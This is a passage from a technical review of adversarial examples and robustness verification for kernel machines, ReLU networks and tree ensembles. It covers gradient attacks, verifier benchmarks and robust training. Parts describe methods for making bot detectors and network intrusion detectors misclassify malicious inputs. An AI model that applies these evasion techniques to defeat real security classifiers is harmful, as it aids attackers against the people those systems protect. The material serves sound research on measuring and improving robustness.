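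Their main experiment attacks a logistic regression model that detects Twitter bots with 88% accuracy. They divided each numerical feature into 20 ranges, and one change moves a feature to a neighbouring range. On average, 2.2 changes were enough to get a bot classified as human. A* expanded up to 32 times fewer inputs than a search without estimates. The minimal L1 distance for continuous inputs was up to 26 times lower than the true minimum, so relying on it alone would have made the detector look much easier to fool than it was.

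Multiplying the estimate by a factor ε above 1 speeds up the search, and the cost of the resulting example is at most ε times the minimum. With ε = 5, the running time fell by three orders of magnitude, and every example found was still minimal.

### Kernel machines

A kernel support vector machine compares the input with a set of training points x_i, called support vectors:

F(x) = Σ α_i·y_i·k(x_i, x) − b

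The kernel k measures similarity, y_i is the label of the i-th support vector, and α_i is its weight. A linear kernel gives a linear classifier. The popular Gaussian kernel, k(x, x′) = exp(−γ‖x − x′‖²), gives a smooth score and a curved boundary. With this kernel, there are no flat-sided regions to list, and the set of inputs with a wrong label is generally not convex, so an optimiser can stop at a local minimum.

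Kulynych and colleagues also ran A* on a support vector machine with a Gaussian kernel, using a linear approximation of the score to estimate the remaining cost. This approximation can overestimate the cost, so it is not admissible, and A* is not guaranteed to find minimal examples. A search without estimates confirmed that all the examples A* found were minimal.

Robustness certificates exist for kernel classifiers. A kernel implicitly maps each input x to a point Φ(x) in a space where the classifier is linear. For a Gaussian kernel, changing the input by an L2 distance of c moves this point by √(2 − 2·exp(−γc²)). The score therefore changes by at most that distance times the length of the weight vector in that space.

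Suppose there is one feature, γ = 1, b = 0, and two support vectors with weight 1, at 0 with label +1 and at 2 with label −1. By symmetry, the label changes at 1, so the minimal distance from the input 0 is 1. The score at 0 is 0.98 and the weight vector has length 1.40, which certifies a radius of only 0.53. The bound is loose because it allows movement in every direction of the new space, including those that no real input can produce. This example contradicts a theorem in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines* (2008), which states that the two worst cases are equal. Only the upper bound on the score change holds in general.

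Ranzato and Zanella (2019), in *Robustness Verification of Support Vector Machines*, bound the score directly. The simplest method computes a range for each support vector's term and adds the ranges. In their example, which has four support vectors and a polynomial kernel of degree 2, this puts the score between −9.23 and 12.74 within an L-infinity radius of 1. That range includes both signs, so it doesn't certify the radius. As with the tree-wise sum, the bound is loose because no single input produces the worst case of every term. They therefore also track how each term depends on each feature, so that opposing effects cancel. This narrows the range to between 0.20 and 3.07, which is entirely positive and certifies the radius.

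*Evaluating robustness of support vector machines with the Lagrangian dual approach* (2023) obtains lower bounds from a dual problem and certifies more test images than the previous best method on both MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. For nearest neighbours, the dual optimum equals the minimal distance because each program is convex. With nonlinear kernels a gap can remain. (Kernels of degree 2 are an exception under the L2 distance, because the dual bound is exact for a single quadratic constraint.)

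On MNIST, Ranzato and Zanella certified a considerably larger share of test images for kernel machines than DeepPoly, a verifier for neural networks, did for deep networks. The difference may partly reflect the verifiers rather than the models. In *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines*, Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) used attacks instead of certificates and estimated minimal distances by bisection with AutoAttack on 388 Fashion-MNIST images. For the median image, a kernel machine without any robust training had a larger estimated distance than a neural network trained on adversarial examples. These distances are only upper bounds, and the attacks were designed for neural networks. Yadav and colleagues doubt that this distorted their findings, and an attack that does not use exact gradients mostly gave similar results. For a group of models that approximate one type of kernel with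 random features, however, the gradient-based attacks had substantially overstated the robustness.

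## Heuristic attacks and exact verification on neural networks

ReLU networks, the most common kind of neural network, also divide the input space into flat-sided regions. A ReLU network passes the input through layers of weighted sums and, after every layer except the last, replaces negative values with zero using the function ReLU(z) = max(z, 0). Each place where the network applies this function is a hidden unit. The score is linear as long as no unit switches between zero and positive. The score is also continuous and usually has a nonzero gradient, which an attack can use to find a small change that lowers the margin.

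The example from here on is a network with one feature z and one hidden unit, whose margin is

m(z) = 1.4 − 2z − 12·ReLU(0.45 − z)

| Feature value | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margin | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0 |

The input is 0.50, and a margin of zero counts as a failure of the classifier. The nearest adversarial example is at 0.40, so the minimal distance is 0.10. But the margin falls to the right of the input and at first rises to the left, so the gradient points towards 0.70, which is twice as far away.

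### Three ways to follow the gradient

The fast gradient method takes a single step. It computes the gradient of the loss ℓ, a number that grows as the network becomes less confident in the true label y, and moves every feature by ε in the direction that raises the loss:

x′ = clip(x + ε·sign(∇ℓ(x, y)))

The clip function keeps features within the allowed range. For a linear classifier, this step is the best possible change under the L-infinity distance. In the example, a step of 0.15 leads to 0.65, where the margin is still 0.1, and a step of 0.20 reaches the adversarial example at 0.70.

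Projected gradient descent, also called the basic iterative method, takes many smaller steps. After each one it recomputes the gradient and pulls every feature back to within a chosen radius of the original. This helps when the slope changes between steps, but the attack can still move in the wrong direction. With a radius of 0.15 and steps of 0.05, it moves from 0.50 to 0.55, 0.60 and 0.65 and stops there, although the model misclassifies every input from 0.35 to 0.40, which is also within the radius.

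Starting from a random point within the radius can help, because a third of the possible starting points lie below 0.45, where the gradient leads left. In an image with thousands of pixels, the starting points that lead to the nearest adversarial example may be much rarer.

Both methods search within a fixed radius, so estimating the minimal distance means repeating them to find the smallest radius at which they succeed. The Carlini-Wagner attack instead includes the distance in what it minimises:

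d(x, x′) + c·g(x′), where g(x′) = max(highest score among the other labels − score of the target label, 0)

The second term is zero once the target label's score is at least as high as every other label's. If the constant c is too small, the attack stays at the original input, and if c is too large, the distance has little effect on the search, so the attack tries several values of c.

In the example, g is the margin, or zero if the margin is negative. With c = 1, the sum is 0.40 at the original input, 0.20 at 0.70 and 0.10 at 0.40. The sum is lowest at 0.40, the minimal adversarial example, but gradient descent moves to 0.70 because moving left from 0.50 at first raises both terms. The point 0.70 is a local minimum, meaning that every input close to it gives a higher sum.

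Like any heuristic attack, all three give only an upper bound on the minimal distance, because they don't rule out closer adversarial examples among inputs they never visited. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026), which combines several minimum-distance attacks, states this bound explicitly. It also notes that a search aimed at one wrong label may end at another, which still counts when any wrong label will do. Aiming at several labels in turn can therefore lower the upper bound.

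### Defences that hide the gradient

A defence can make these attacks fail without making the network more robust. Suppose we round the feature to the nearest multiple of 0.1 before it enters the example network. The margin is then piecewise constant, as in a tree ensemble, so the gradient is zero and all three attacks stay at their starting points. But any value just below 0.45 rounds to 0.40 and gets the wrong label. Rounding has therefore made the network easier to fool, reducing the minimal distance from 0.10 to 0.05, even though the attacks fail.

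This problem has affected published defences. Carlini and colleagues cite a 2018 paper on "obfuscated gradients" that broke seven of the defences accepted at that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. They propose computing exact minimal distances as a remedy, because a defence that only disables current attacks does not increase these distances.

### How a complete verifier works

For the example network, we can find the minimal distance by treating each side of 0.45 as a linear classifier. The right side gives 0.20 and the left side gives 0.10. A network with n hidden units can have up to 2^n combinations of on (positive) and off (zero) units, so complete verifiers need a way to avoid listing them all.

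Most of them start by computing bounds. To test a radius of 0.08, let z range from 0.42 to 0.58. The hidden unit then outputs at most 0.03, so the margin is at least 1.4 − 2·0.58 − 12·0.03 = −0.12. This lower bound is negative, so it does not certify the radius. The calculation uses z = 0.58 in one term and z = 0.42 in the other, much as the tree-wise sum combines incompatible worst cases.

A tighter bound accounts for how the unit depends on the input. Over this range, ReLU(0.45 − z) is at most 0.1875·(0.58 − z). Substituting this linear bound gives a margin of at least 0.095 + 0.25z, which is 0.2 or more, so the radius is safe. Many current verifiers propagate such linear bounds through the network layer by layer.

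In large networks the errors of the lines add up, and the bound may become too low. The verifier then picks a unit and bounds the margin separately for the unit being off and on, much as a MILP solver branches on its variables. In the example, if the unit is off, z is at least 0.45 and the margin is at least 0.24. If it is on, z is at most 0.45 and the margin is at least 0.2. Repeating such splits eventually settles every case, but may take exponential time.

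Reluplex, the verifier that Carlini and colleagues used, extends the simplex method for linear programs to handle ReLU constraints as well as linear equations. It was built for the L-infinity distance, and Carlini and colleagues added the L1 distance by writing |x| as ReLU(2x) − x. This adds one ReLU constraint for each of the 784 pixels, which made the L1 tests slower.

### The first measurement of the gap

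To measure how close attacks on neural networks come to the minimal distance, Carlini and colleagues trained a network with three hidden layers of 24 units each to classify handwritten digits. It had about 20,000 weights and was 97% accurate. For each of ten test images, they searched for the nearest image that the network would assign to each of the nine wrong labels, 90 cases in all. The Carlini-Wagner attack supplied a first adversarial example, and bisection with Reluplex then located the minimal distance to within 0.001.

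They repeated this for a second network of the same design that was adversarially trained, meaning its training data included adversarial examples generated against it as it learned. When Reluplex ran out of time, they kept the closest adversarial example found so far.

| Training and distance | Cases finished | Attack, finished cases | Minimal distance, finished cases | Attack, all 90 | Closest known, all 90 |
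|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, L-infinity | 38 | 0.042 | 0.038 | 0.063 | 0.061 |
| Normal, L1 | 6 | 1.94 | 1.73 | 7.55 | 7.49 |
| Adversarial, L-infinity | 81 | 0.211 | 0.193 | 0.219 | 0.203 |
| Adversarial, L1 | 64 | 6.44 | 6.36 | 8.19 | 8.13 |

For the normally trained network under the L-infinity distance, the minimal distance was on average 11.6% smaller than the attack's in the cases where verification finished. The gap varied a lot, and in many cases it was 30% or 40%.

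Carlini and colleagues traced these failures to local minima. Gradient descent found the minimal example when they moved the starting point slightly towards it, but moving the starting point randomly by a small amount hardly helped. An attack that did badly for one wrong label also tended to do badly for the others on the same image. In the most extreme cases, the gradient at first led away from the minimal examples for most labels.

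The timeouts bias these averages. From the published figures, the average attack distance in the 52 unfinished cases works out at about 0.078, nearly twice the average in the finished ones, so Reluplex mostly finished the cases with close adversarial examples. In the unfinished cases, Reluplex had improved on the attack by only about 2% when time ran out. Closer examples may still exist, so this small improvement doesn't show that the attack did better on the hard cases. For the same reason, the average improvement of 6.0% over all 90 cases is a lower bound on the average gap between the attack's distance and the true minimum.

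Reluplex finished 35 L-infinity cases for both the normal and the adversarially trained network. In these cases, adversarial training raised the average minimal distance from 0.039 to 0.165, a factor of 4.2. (The paper calls this an improvement of 423%, but it is an increase of 323%.) This is strong evidence that the training did more than disable current attacks, because no future attack can find an adversarial example closer than the minimal distance. However, the same caution applies, because the 35 cases are mostly ones where the normal network was easy to fool. Over all 90 cases, the distances to the closest known adversarial examples rose by a factor of only 3.3, though these are upper bounds on the minimal distances for both networks.

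In seven of the 35 cases, adversarial training made the network less robust, reducing the minimal distance by 12.8% on average. Verification improved on the Carlini-Wagner attack's results by about as much as it had before the training, so the training did not make the network especially resistant to that attack.

Reluplex finished 81 L-infinity cases for the adversarially trained network but only 38 for the normal one. Carlini and colleagues could not explain the difference. They suspected that the adversarially trained network switched fewer hidden units on or off between the original and the adversarial example, but found no significant difference. In contrast, the hardened boosted trees of Kantchelian and colleagues were much slower to solve than the original ones.

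### A larger measurement

Marro and Lombardi (2023) repeated the comparison on a much larger scale in *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*. They used about 2,250 images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs of ten kinds of object). For each dataset, they trained nine networks with between 2,000 and 80,000 parameters, three normally and six with forms of adversarial training. They tried six attacks and random noise on each image, kept the closest adversarial example, and compared its L-infinity distance with the exact minimum, which MIPVerify computes by solving a MILP.

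On average, the attacks' distance was 4.1% above the minimum on MNIST and 2.2% above it on CIFAR-10. The gap is smaller than Carlini and colleagues found, and combining several attacks probably explains part of the improvement. It is also much smaller than for boosted trees on images, where the leaf-tuple attack's average distance was 1.5 to 2.2 times the minimum.

More computation did not clearly make the attacks more accurate. A faster version had average errors of 4.7% and 2.0%. It took eight hours on one desktop computer with a graphics card, while the whole experiment took about 45,000 core-hours on a cluster. With around 40,000 combinations of image and network, the fast attacks averaged under a second per combination, and an exact distance took roughly an hour of processor time.

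The errors were also predictable. A straight line fitted to the attack distances explained more than 99% of the variation in the exact distances, so Marro and Lombardi suggest using such a line to correct the attacks' estimates. The corrected estimate may well be closer to the exact distance, but it no longer bounds that distance from above or below.

Like Carlini and colleagues, they left out the cases that the solver could not finish, about 12% on MNIST and 16% on CIFAR-10. The attacks may do worse on these cases. The networks were also weak, and the normally trained ones classified only 48% to 56% of the CIFAR-10 images correctly. We therefore can't tell from these results how close attacks come to the minimum on networks that people would use.

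### The size of network that verifiers can handle

Verifiers have improved a great deal since Reluplex, which could handle only a few hundred hidden units. VNN-COMP, an annual competition since 2020, runs them on standard hardware with a time limit for each test. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports eight teams and 25 benchmarks. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists 13 tools and 30 benchmarks for the latest edition.

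The winner was again α,β-CROWN, which combines linear bounds with splitting and runs on graphics cards. It settled 3,164 of the 3,373 tests in the main track, or 94%. Nearly a third of these tests come from one benchmark of very small text classifiers, so results on image classifiers are more informative:

| Networks | Parameters | Tests | Time limit per test | Certified | Counterexample found | Unsettled |
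|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, three image datasets | 0.6 or 1.1 million | 180 | 30 s | 25 | 127 | 28 |
| Residual networks, CIFAR-100 | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 100 s | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Residual network, TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 200 | 100 s | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| Vision transformers, CIFAR-10 | about 70,000 | 200 | 100 s | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Binarised networks, traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 45 | 8 min | 0 | 36 | 9 |
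| VGG16, ImageNet | 138 million | 18 | 20 min on average | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The number of parameters predicts difficulty poorly, as the number of trees did for ensembles. The transformers are about fifty times smaller than the residual networks, but the verifier left a larger share of the transformers' tests unsettled. Some of the VGG16 tests allow changes to only a single pixel, so the result for that network is less impressive than it looks. The choice of images also affects the shares. For example, the benchmark's organisers removed most of the CIFAR-100 images that a simple method could certify.

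Networks trained to be easy to certify can still be hard to verify. Kaulen ran α,β-CROWN on all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images for two such networks, with an L-infinity radius of 2/255 and up to 1,000 seconds per image. For the wider network, the verifier certified 60.3% of images and ran out of time on 14.3%, so the robust test error is between 25.4% and 39.7%. For the narrower one, the range is 27.4% to 34.0%. Since the first range contains the second, we can't tell which network is more robust.

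The competition also shows that gradient attacks can fail badly. One benchmark contains adversarial examples that its designers hid from projected gradient descent. The baseline tool SuperSimple, which attacks with projected gradient descent, found none, while α,β-CROWN found 45 in 60 tests. These networks are artificial, so the result doesn't show how often such failures happen in practice.

A certificate is only as reliable as the software that produces it. Ladner and colleagues count one incorrect result for α,β-CROWN, 94 for NeuralSAT and 58 for nnenum. They can catch a wrong certificate only if another tool finds a valid counterexample. For the transformers in the table, a tool called ACT reported certifying all 200 images. No other tool found a counterexample, but ACT settled only 24.5% of the CIFAR-100 tests and gave ten incorrect results elsewhere, so this result needs checking. The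 organisers want verifiers to supply proofs that others can check, but only as a longer-term goal.

Vibecheck placed second, close behind the winner, and had no incorrect results. Its developers wrote it in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding assistant.

Rounding can also affect results close to the decision boundary. The 2026 rules require a counterexample to lie exactly within the allowed radius, because a tolerance there could turn a safe input into a vulnerable one. If the counterexample's scores miss the required values by at most 0.0001, the tool that submitted it still gets full points, but the organisers do not use it to penalise a tool that certified the input. Minimal adversarial examples lie on or next to the boundary, so they are especially sensitive to rounding and tolerances.

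All of these tests use fixed specifications. To find a minimal distance with the same tools, we would have to bisect over the radius, which would take perhaps ten tests per image. A single timeout would leave a gap between the bounds.

### Current comparisons of attacks

For networks too large to verify, researchers compare attacks with each other. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) tested 102 implementations of 20 gradient-based attacks on five CIFAR-10 networks and four ImageNet networks. Each attack could run the network forwards or backwards at most 2,000 times per image.

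For every image, they recorded the smallest distance that any attack found. They then compared how quickly accuracy falls with increasing radius under each attack and under this combined best result. An attack that always matches the best result scores 100%. These are the highest-scoring attacks on CIFAR-10:

| Distance | Attack | Score |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | σ-zero | 98.4% |
| L1 | PDPGD | 93.2% |
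| L2 | DDN | 92.9% |
| L-infinity | APGD, aimed at several labels in turn | 97.6% |

APGD is a version of projected gradient descent that adapts its step size. None of the top-ranked attacks uses a fixed step size, and nearly all rescale the gradient so that its length doesn't determine the step size. The fast gradient method scored 62.9% under L-infinity, and two library versions of the Carlini-Wagner attack scored 62.5%.

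The implementation can matter more than the choice of attack. Under L1, APGD scored 90.9% with the original code but only 26% with the version in the library ART. By default, the ART version restarts five times and uses up its budget before it reaches small radii. Removing the limit on the distance is a useful check, since a working attack should then always succeed. Under this check, one implementation succeeded on only 38% of the images, which points to a faulty attack rather than a robust network.

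Cinà and colleagues' "optimality" score measures closeness to the best known attack, because the true minimum is unknown. If every attack on the one-unit network returned 0.70, all would score 100%, although the minimal example is half as far away. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) calls the same combined result an "empirical lower envelope". It is the lowest of the attack curves, but it still gives an upper bound on the minimal distances.

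Marro and Lombardi published their exact and heuristic adversarial examples as a dataset called UG100. Testing the AttackBench attacks on it would show how far the best attacks' results are from the true minimum, at least on small networks.

### Attacks and verifiers compared

| | Heuristic attack | Complete verifier |
|---|---|---|
| What it proves when it succeeds | The minimal distance is at most the distance found | Whether an adversarial example exists within a given radius |
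| What follows when it fails | Nothing | The radius remains undecided |
| Cost per image for small networks, from Marro and Lombardi | Under a second for the fast set of attacks | About an hour of processor time for the minimal distance |
| Scale | Standard ImageNet networks | Minimal distances for up to about 80,000 parameters, and many tests of a single radius for a few million |

Whether minimal adversarial distances can be computed exactly depends on a model's size as well as its type. Exact distances are available for small neural networks but can be infeasible to compute for large tree ensembles. Marro and Lombardi prove that deciding whether an adversarial example exists within a given L-infinity radius is NP-complete for ReLU networks. Exact evasion is also NP-complete for tree ensembles.

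Like the proof for trees, theirs uses 3-SAT. For the clause "x₀ or not x₁ or x₂", a ReLU network can use the hidden unit

ReLU((1 − x₀) + x₁ + (1 − x₂) − 2)

If every variable is 0 or 1, this unit outputs 1 when the clause is false and 0 when it is true, so the outputs of all such units sum to zero exactly when every clause is true. Additional units can detect values strictly between 0 and 1, which have no meaning in the original problem.

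These are worst-case results, and particular problems may be easy. VNN-COMP includes 100 networks built from random 3-SAT problems with up to 100 variables, and four of the tools solved all 100.

Finding a minimal adversarial example exactly is fast for any ensemble of boosted stumps under the L-infinity distance, and also for single trees and the one-nearest-neighbour rule. No known exact method is fast for every ReLU network.

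### The 2016 comparison of seven models

The difference between exact and attack distances also affects comparisons between kinds of classifier. Kantchelian and colleagues compared seven models that tell handwritten 2s from 6s, including boosted trees, a random forest, linear classifiers and a neural network. They concluded that both kinds of tree ensemble were extremely easy to evade. The distances for the tree ensembles were exact, but the neural network's came from an attack.

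The conclusion about the trees does not depend on the network, because the solver proved the size of the smallest change that fools these particular ensembles on the images tested. The comparison with the linear classifiers can be equally firm, since their minimal distances can also be computed.

A ranking that places the network above the trees in robustness is less certain. If the exact distance for a tree ensemble is 0.06 and an attack on the network finds an adversarial example at 0.15, the network's minimal distance could be anything up to 0.15, including less than 0.06. If the attack had instead found an example at 0.04, the network would certainly be less robust than the trees on that image.

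Later measurements make a large error less likely. On small networks, good attacks overestimated the minimal distance by an average of a few per cent to just over ten per cent, so an error by a factor of 2.5 would be unusual. But the 2016 comparison came before the Carlini-Wagner attack and most of the attacks that now lead AttackBench, and nobody can infer the quality of one attack from the results of others. The ranking is probably right for models whose distances differ widely and unreliable for those with similar distances.

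Even with exact distances for all seven models, the ranking would apply only to those trained models, not to trees and networks in general, because differences in training can outweigh differences between kinds of model. Adversarial training alone multiplied the minimal distance of Carlini and colleagues' network by about four in the cases they could finish. For boosted trees that separate 2s from 6s, robust training raised the average minimal distance from less than 0.1 to more than 0.3.

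A complete verifier could check the ranking without computing the network's minimal distances. For each image, it would test the network at a radius equal to the trees' exact distance. A certificate would prove that the network is at least as robust as the trees on that image, and an adversarial example strictly inside the radius would prove that it is less robust.

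## What exact minimal distances have shown about trained models

Two of the seven models in the 2016 comparison were linear classifiers with the same test error, 1.5%. They differed mainly in whether training penalised the sum of the absolute weights (L1 regularisation) or the sum of their squares (L2 regularisation). Kantchelian and colleagues found the L1-regularised model much easier to evade, despite their equal test error. L1 regularisation tends to concentrate the weight on a few pixels, and the minimal L1 distance of a linear classifier is its score divided by its largest absolute weight, so a single large weight can make that distance small.

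### Training stumps on the exact worst case

Andriushchenko and Hein used the exact worst-case margin to train stumps as well as to test them. For each possible feature and threshold of a new stump, they computed every training input's worst-case margin m with that stump included, and chose the stump's two outputs to minimise the sum of exp(−m) over the training inputs. For any fixed changes to the inputs, this sum is a convex function of the two outputs, so its maximum over all allowed changes is also convex. The search therefore can't get stuck in a local minimum that isn't the best. Each stump is the best possible addition to the current ensemble, but the finished ensemble may not be the best overall.

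The table compares normal training with training on the exact worst case and training on the stump-by-stump bound. Errors are in percent, and all robust test errors are exact.

| Dataset | L-infinity radius | Test error, normal | Test error, exact training | Robust test error, normal | Robust test error, exact training | Robust test error, bound training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| breast-cancer | 0.3 | 2.9 | 5.1 | 98.5 | 10.9 | 10.9 |
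| diabetes | 0.05 | 24.7 | 27.3 | 54.5 | 31.8 | 33.1 |
| cod-rna | 0.025 | 4.7 | 11.2 | 42.8 | 22.6 | 22.4 |
| Handwritten 1 or 5 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 85.4 | 3.6 | 3.3 |
| Handwritten 2 or 6 | 0.3 | 1.7 | 3.0 | 99.9 | 9.2 | 9.1 |
| Sandals or sneakers | 0.1 | 2.4 | 5.7 | 100 | 10.8 | 11.8 |
| Speed limit 100 or roadworks | 8/255 | 1.1 | 2.0 | 9.9 | 6.7 | 8.9 |
| Speed limit 30 or 70 | 8/255 | 11.3 | 12.9 | 53.7 | 27.6 | 26.9 |

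For 2s and 6s, exact training cut robust test error from 99.9% to 9.2%, while ordinary test error rose from 1.7% to 3.0%. Ordinary test error rose more on cod-rna, where it more than doubled.

Exact distances mattered less for training than for measurement. Training on the bound took about a quarter of the time of exact training and gave the lower robust test error on four datasets, while exact training did so on three. Training on examples from the cube attack did much worse, leaving stumps with a robust test error of 22.5% and an ordinary test error of 9.7% on 2s and 6s. Deeper trees did better than stumps, with a robust test error of 3.8% and an ordinary test error of 0.7% after robust training.

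Robust test error needs to be read alongside ordinary test error, because a classifier that always gives the same label has no adversarial examples. Gerlach and colleagues suspect that some of their boosted trees became more robust by giving most inputs the majority label.

### What the minimal examples look like

Andriushchenko and Hein drew the minimal adversarial examples for stumps that separate 1s from 5s and 2s from 6s, and printed the L-infinity distance above each image. For normally trained stumps, the changes are tiny and often invisible. For robust stumps, they are easy to see and appear where one would expect the other digit to have ink. But the altered images do not look like something between a 2 and a 6, although they can for robust neural networks. Andriushchenko and Hein did not expect this from such simple classifiers.

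Most of the distances for the robust stumps are only slightly above 0.3, the radius used in training. This is expected, since the training penalty doesn't cover anything outside that radius. The robust test error, 9.2% at radius 0.3, could therefore be far higher at 0.35. There are too few printed images to tell how much higher, but computing the minimal distance for every test image would show this.

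The images for boosted trees come from the cube attack combined with bisection, so their distances are only upper bounds. These bounds are still small enough to show that the normally trained trees are fragile, since several digits change label at a distance of 0.004, about one of the 255 steps between black and white.

The thresholds explain both results. In robust training, the candidate thresholds lie just out of reach of each training input. With a radius of 0.3, that is just above 0.3 for a black pixel (0) and just below 0.7 for a white one (1). If several are equally good, the middle one is used. The robust trees for 2s and 6s therefore have almost all their thresholds between 0.3 and 0.7, while normal training puts most of them close to 0 or 1. The robust breast-cancer trees also have no thresholds above 0.7. Training on examples from the cube attack moved many thresholds inwards too,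 but left quite a few near 0 and 1, where a small change still crosses them.

### Hardening against one distance

Kantchelian and colleagues hardened their trees against L0 changes only. In each round of boosting, a fast attack altered up to 28 of the 784 pixels in every training image, too few to make a human read a 2 as a 6. Over 1,000 rounds, training used more than 11 million altered images. The hardened trees had a test error of 0.20%, compared with 0.25% for the original trees, a difference of one image.

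The hardened trees appeared more robust than any of the other models under the L0 distance, but they were clearly less robust than the original trees under the L1, L2 and L-infinity distances.

The evidence for the loss is stronger than the evidence for the gain, because the distances are exact for the original trees but only upper bounds for the hardened trees. If an upper bound is below the original model's minimum, the hardened model is certainly weaker on that image. A larger L0 upper bound doesn't prove that the hardened model is stronger, because its true minimum could still be below the original's.

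Kantchelian and colleagues do not explain the loss. One possible reason is that an ensemble that can't depend on any set of 28 pixels has to spread its decision over many more, so small changes to all of them add up. The breast-cancer stumps described earlier showed the reverse pattern, resisting L-infinity changes but not L0 ones.

### An exact search on intrusion detectors

These examples all come from small benchmark tasks, mostly images. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, the MILP study of intrusion detectors, covers a random forest of 100 trees and an XGBoost ensemble of 300. Each input uses 82 features to describe a flow, which is one exchange of packets between two computers. The attacker can change 42 of them, such as the number, size and timing of the packets it sends. The other 40, including those that describe the server's replies, stay fixed.

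The search tested L-infinity radii of 0.2 and 0.5 on logarithmic, standardised features. In the original units, a radius of 0.2 lets the attacker multiply a typical feature (strictly, one plus its absolute value) by about 1.9, and a radius of 0.5 by about 5. The test used up to 200 flows from each of six attack families in each of five random splits of the data, or about 5,160 flows per model and radius. The table gives the share of flows that the model detects whatever the attacker does within the radius. Each share is a range because the solver left some flows undecided.

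| Model | Radius 0.2 | Radius 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 99.8–99.9% | 98.8–99.3% |
| XGBoost | 100.0% | 99.3–99.7% |

Across all these tests, the solver found 55 flows that could evade detection and left 49 undecided. It proved that the minimal distance is more than 0.5 for nearly all flows, but it did not compute the distances themselves.

A heuristic attack that tries values on either side of the trees' thresholds reduced XGBoost's detection rate to 99.7% at radius 0.2, meaning about 15 flows evaded it. This conflicts with the exact search, which showed that at most two could. No attack can succeed where a valid certificate exists, so either the two searches used different flows or limits, or one of them contains an error. The heuristic attack rounds and reorders some features after changing them, which may have pushed them outside the radius. The paper doesn't explain the discrepancy,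 which is too small to affect the conclusion that these ensembles are hard to evade under the stated limits.

The paper suggests that the trees are robust because many of their splits use the 40 fixed features, but it does not test this explanation. Repeating the search with all 82 features free to change would test it directly.

The random forest and XGBoost were almost equally robust to altered versions of known attacks, but this robustness did not carry over to new attacks. When the researcher removed one attack family from the training data and tested the models on it, the random forest detected 76.2% of the unseen flows on average and XGBoost detected 40.2%. A certificate covers the neighbourhood of a known attack, and a new family can lie far outside it.

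### Choosing the radius

Robust test error depends on a radius that researchers often choose by convention. Gerlach and colleagues instead computed, for each dataset, the radius at which attacks succeed on 10% of the inputs that a random forest classifies correctly. Their algorithm tests a radius with the MILP, estimates a better one from the result and repeats. It stores the closest adversarial example found for each input, so it can skip inputs whose result is already known.

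The radii ranged from 0.06 for a German credit dataset to the 0.00015 mentioned earlier for card fraud, a factor of about 400, so a single conventional radius would have been too easy a test on one dataset and too hard on another. Forests with deeper trees had smaller radii on the larger datasets, while the number of trees made little difference. Gerlach and colleagues therefore suggest estimating the radius on a forest with fewer trees but nearly the full depth, which is much faster to verify.

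However, the chosen radii did not transfer well to other forests. They later trained new random forests and attacked them at the same radii. Based on the reported median accuracies, the attack changed about 10% of correct decisions on two datasets, as intended, but 1% on census data and 87% on card fraud. Many card payments may have the same minimal distance because one threshold lies very close to a common value. The share of vulnerable inputs would then jump from below 10% to far above it at that distance, so no radius would give 10%.

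### Outputs that rise and fall

*Glitches in Decision Tree Ensemble Models* gives an exact result for a different quantity, the magnitude of a glitch. A glitch consists of three inputs that differ in one feature, where the output goes down and then up, or up and then down, as that feature increases. Its magnitude is the smaller of the two jumps divided by the distance between the outer inputs. None of the three inputs is given in advance, so the search covers the whole input space.

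Searching for a glitch above a given magnitude is NP-complete for ensembles of trees of depth four. The paper's tool extends the MILP of Kantchelian and colleagues with three copies of the variables, one for each input. It found glitches in all 15 models tested and identified the largest glitch in ten of them. It timed out after 5,000 seconds on each of the other five.

In a model that predicts breast cancer, the estimated risk drops and then rises again within a tiny range of a feature that measures dents in cell outlines. Three oncologists confirmed that this makes no medical sense. A minimal distance would show that a patient's prediction is close to changing, but not that it then changes back.

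### The smallest change as an explanation

A counterfactual explanation, such as the smallest change that would get a rejected loan application approved, is a minimal adversarial example used as advice. The applicant wants that change to be small, even though a larger one would make the bank's model harder to manipulate. Both benefit from an exact answer, because a heuristic search may return a larger change than the applicant needs.

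Parmentier and Vidal (2021) developed this approach in *Optimal Counterfactual Explanations in Tree Ensembles*. They write the search as a mixed-integer program and report that it needs far less computation than earlier programs of this kind. They also add constraints that matter more for advising people than for attacking a model. For instance, an applicant cannot become younger, and a 25-year-old is unlikely to have held a mortgage for 20 years.

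To avoid such implausible combinations, Parmentier and Vidal use an isolation forest, a set of trees with random splits that detects unusual inputs. Unusual inputs tend to end up alone in a leaf after a few splits, so a short average path marks an input as an outlier. Each leaf has a fixed path length, so the average is the output of a tree ensemble. One more linear constraint can therefore set a minimum average path length. *Optimal Counterfactual Search in Tree Ensembles*, the 2026 paper on constraint programming, continues this line of research.

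Advising the applicant to make only the minimal change is risky, because it brings them just across the decision boundary. If the bank retrains its model, the same change may no longer be enough. Requiring the new score to exceed the threshold by a set amount makes the advice safer but requires a larger change.

### Inputs that could not occur

The nearest input with a different label may be one that no attacker could produce. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* checks eight identities that hold for all real network flows, such as bytes per second being total bytes divided by duration. Its heuristic attacks did not enforce them, and on average between 74% and 93% of the altered flows broke a given identity. The exact search did not enforce them either. Many of them involve products or ratios of features, which a linear program can't express directly.

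This problem affects adversarial examples much more than certificates. If no input within the radius evades detection, no realistic input within it does either, so the certified shares in the table still hold. But the 55 evasions may not correspond to any real traffic. Enforcing the identities made little difference to the heuristic attacks. At radius 0.5, the random forest detected 99.7% of the flows with the identities enforced and 99.8% without.

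Leaving out inputs that can occur is the more dangerous mistake, because it voids the certificate. The search assumes that the attacker cannot affect the server's replies, but changing the request may well change the length of the reply, and the certificates do not cover that case.

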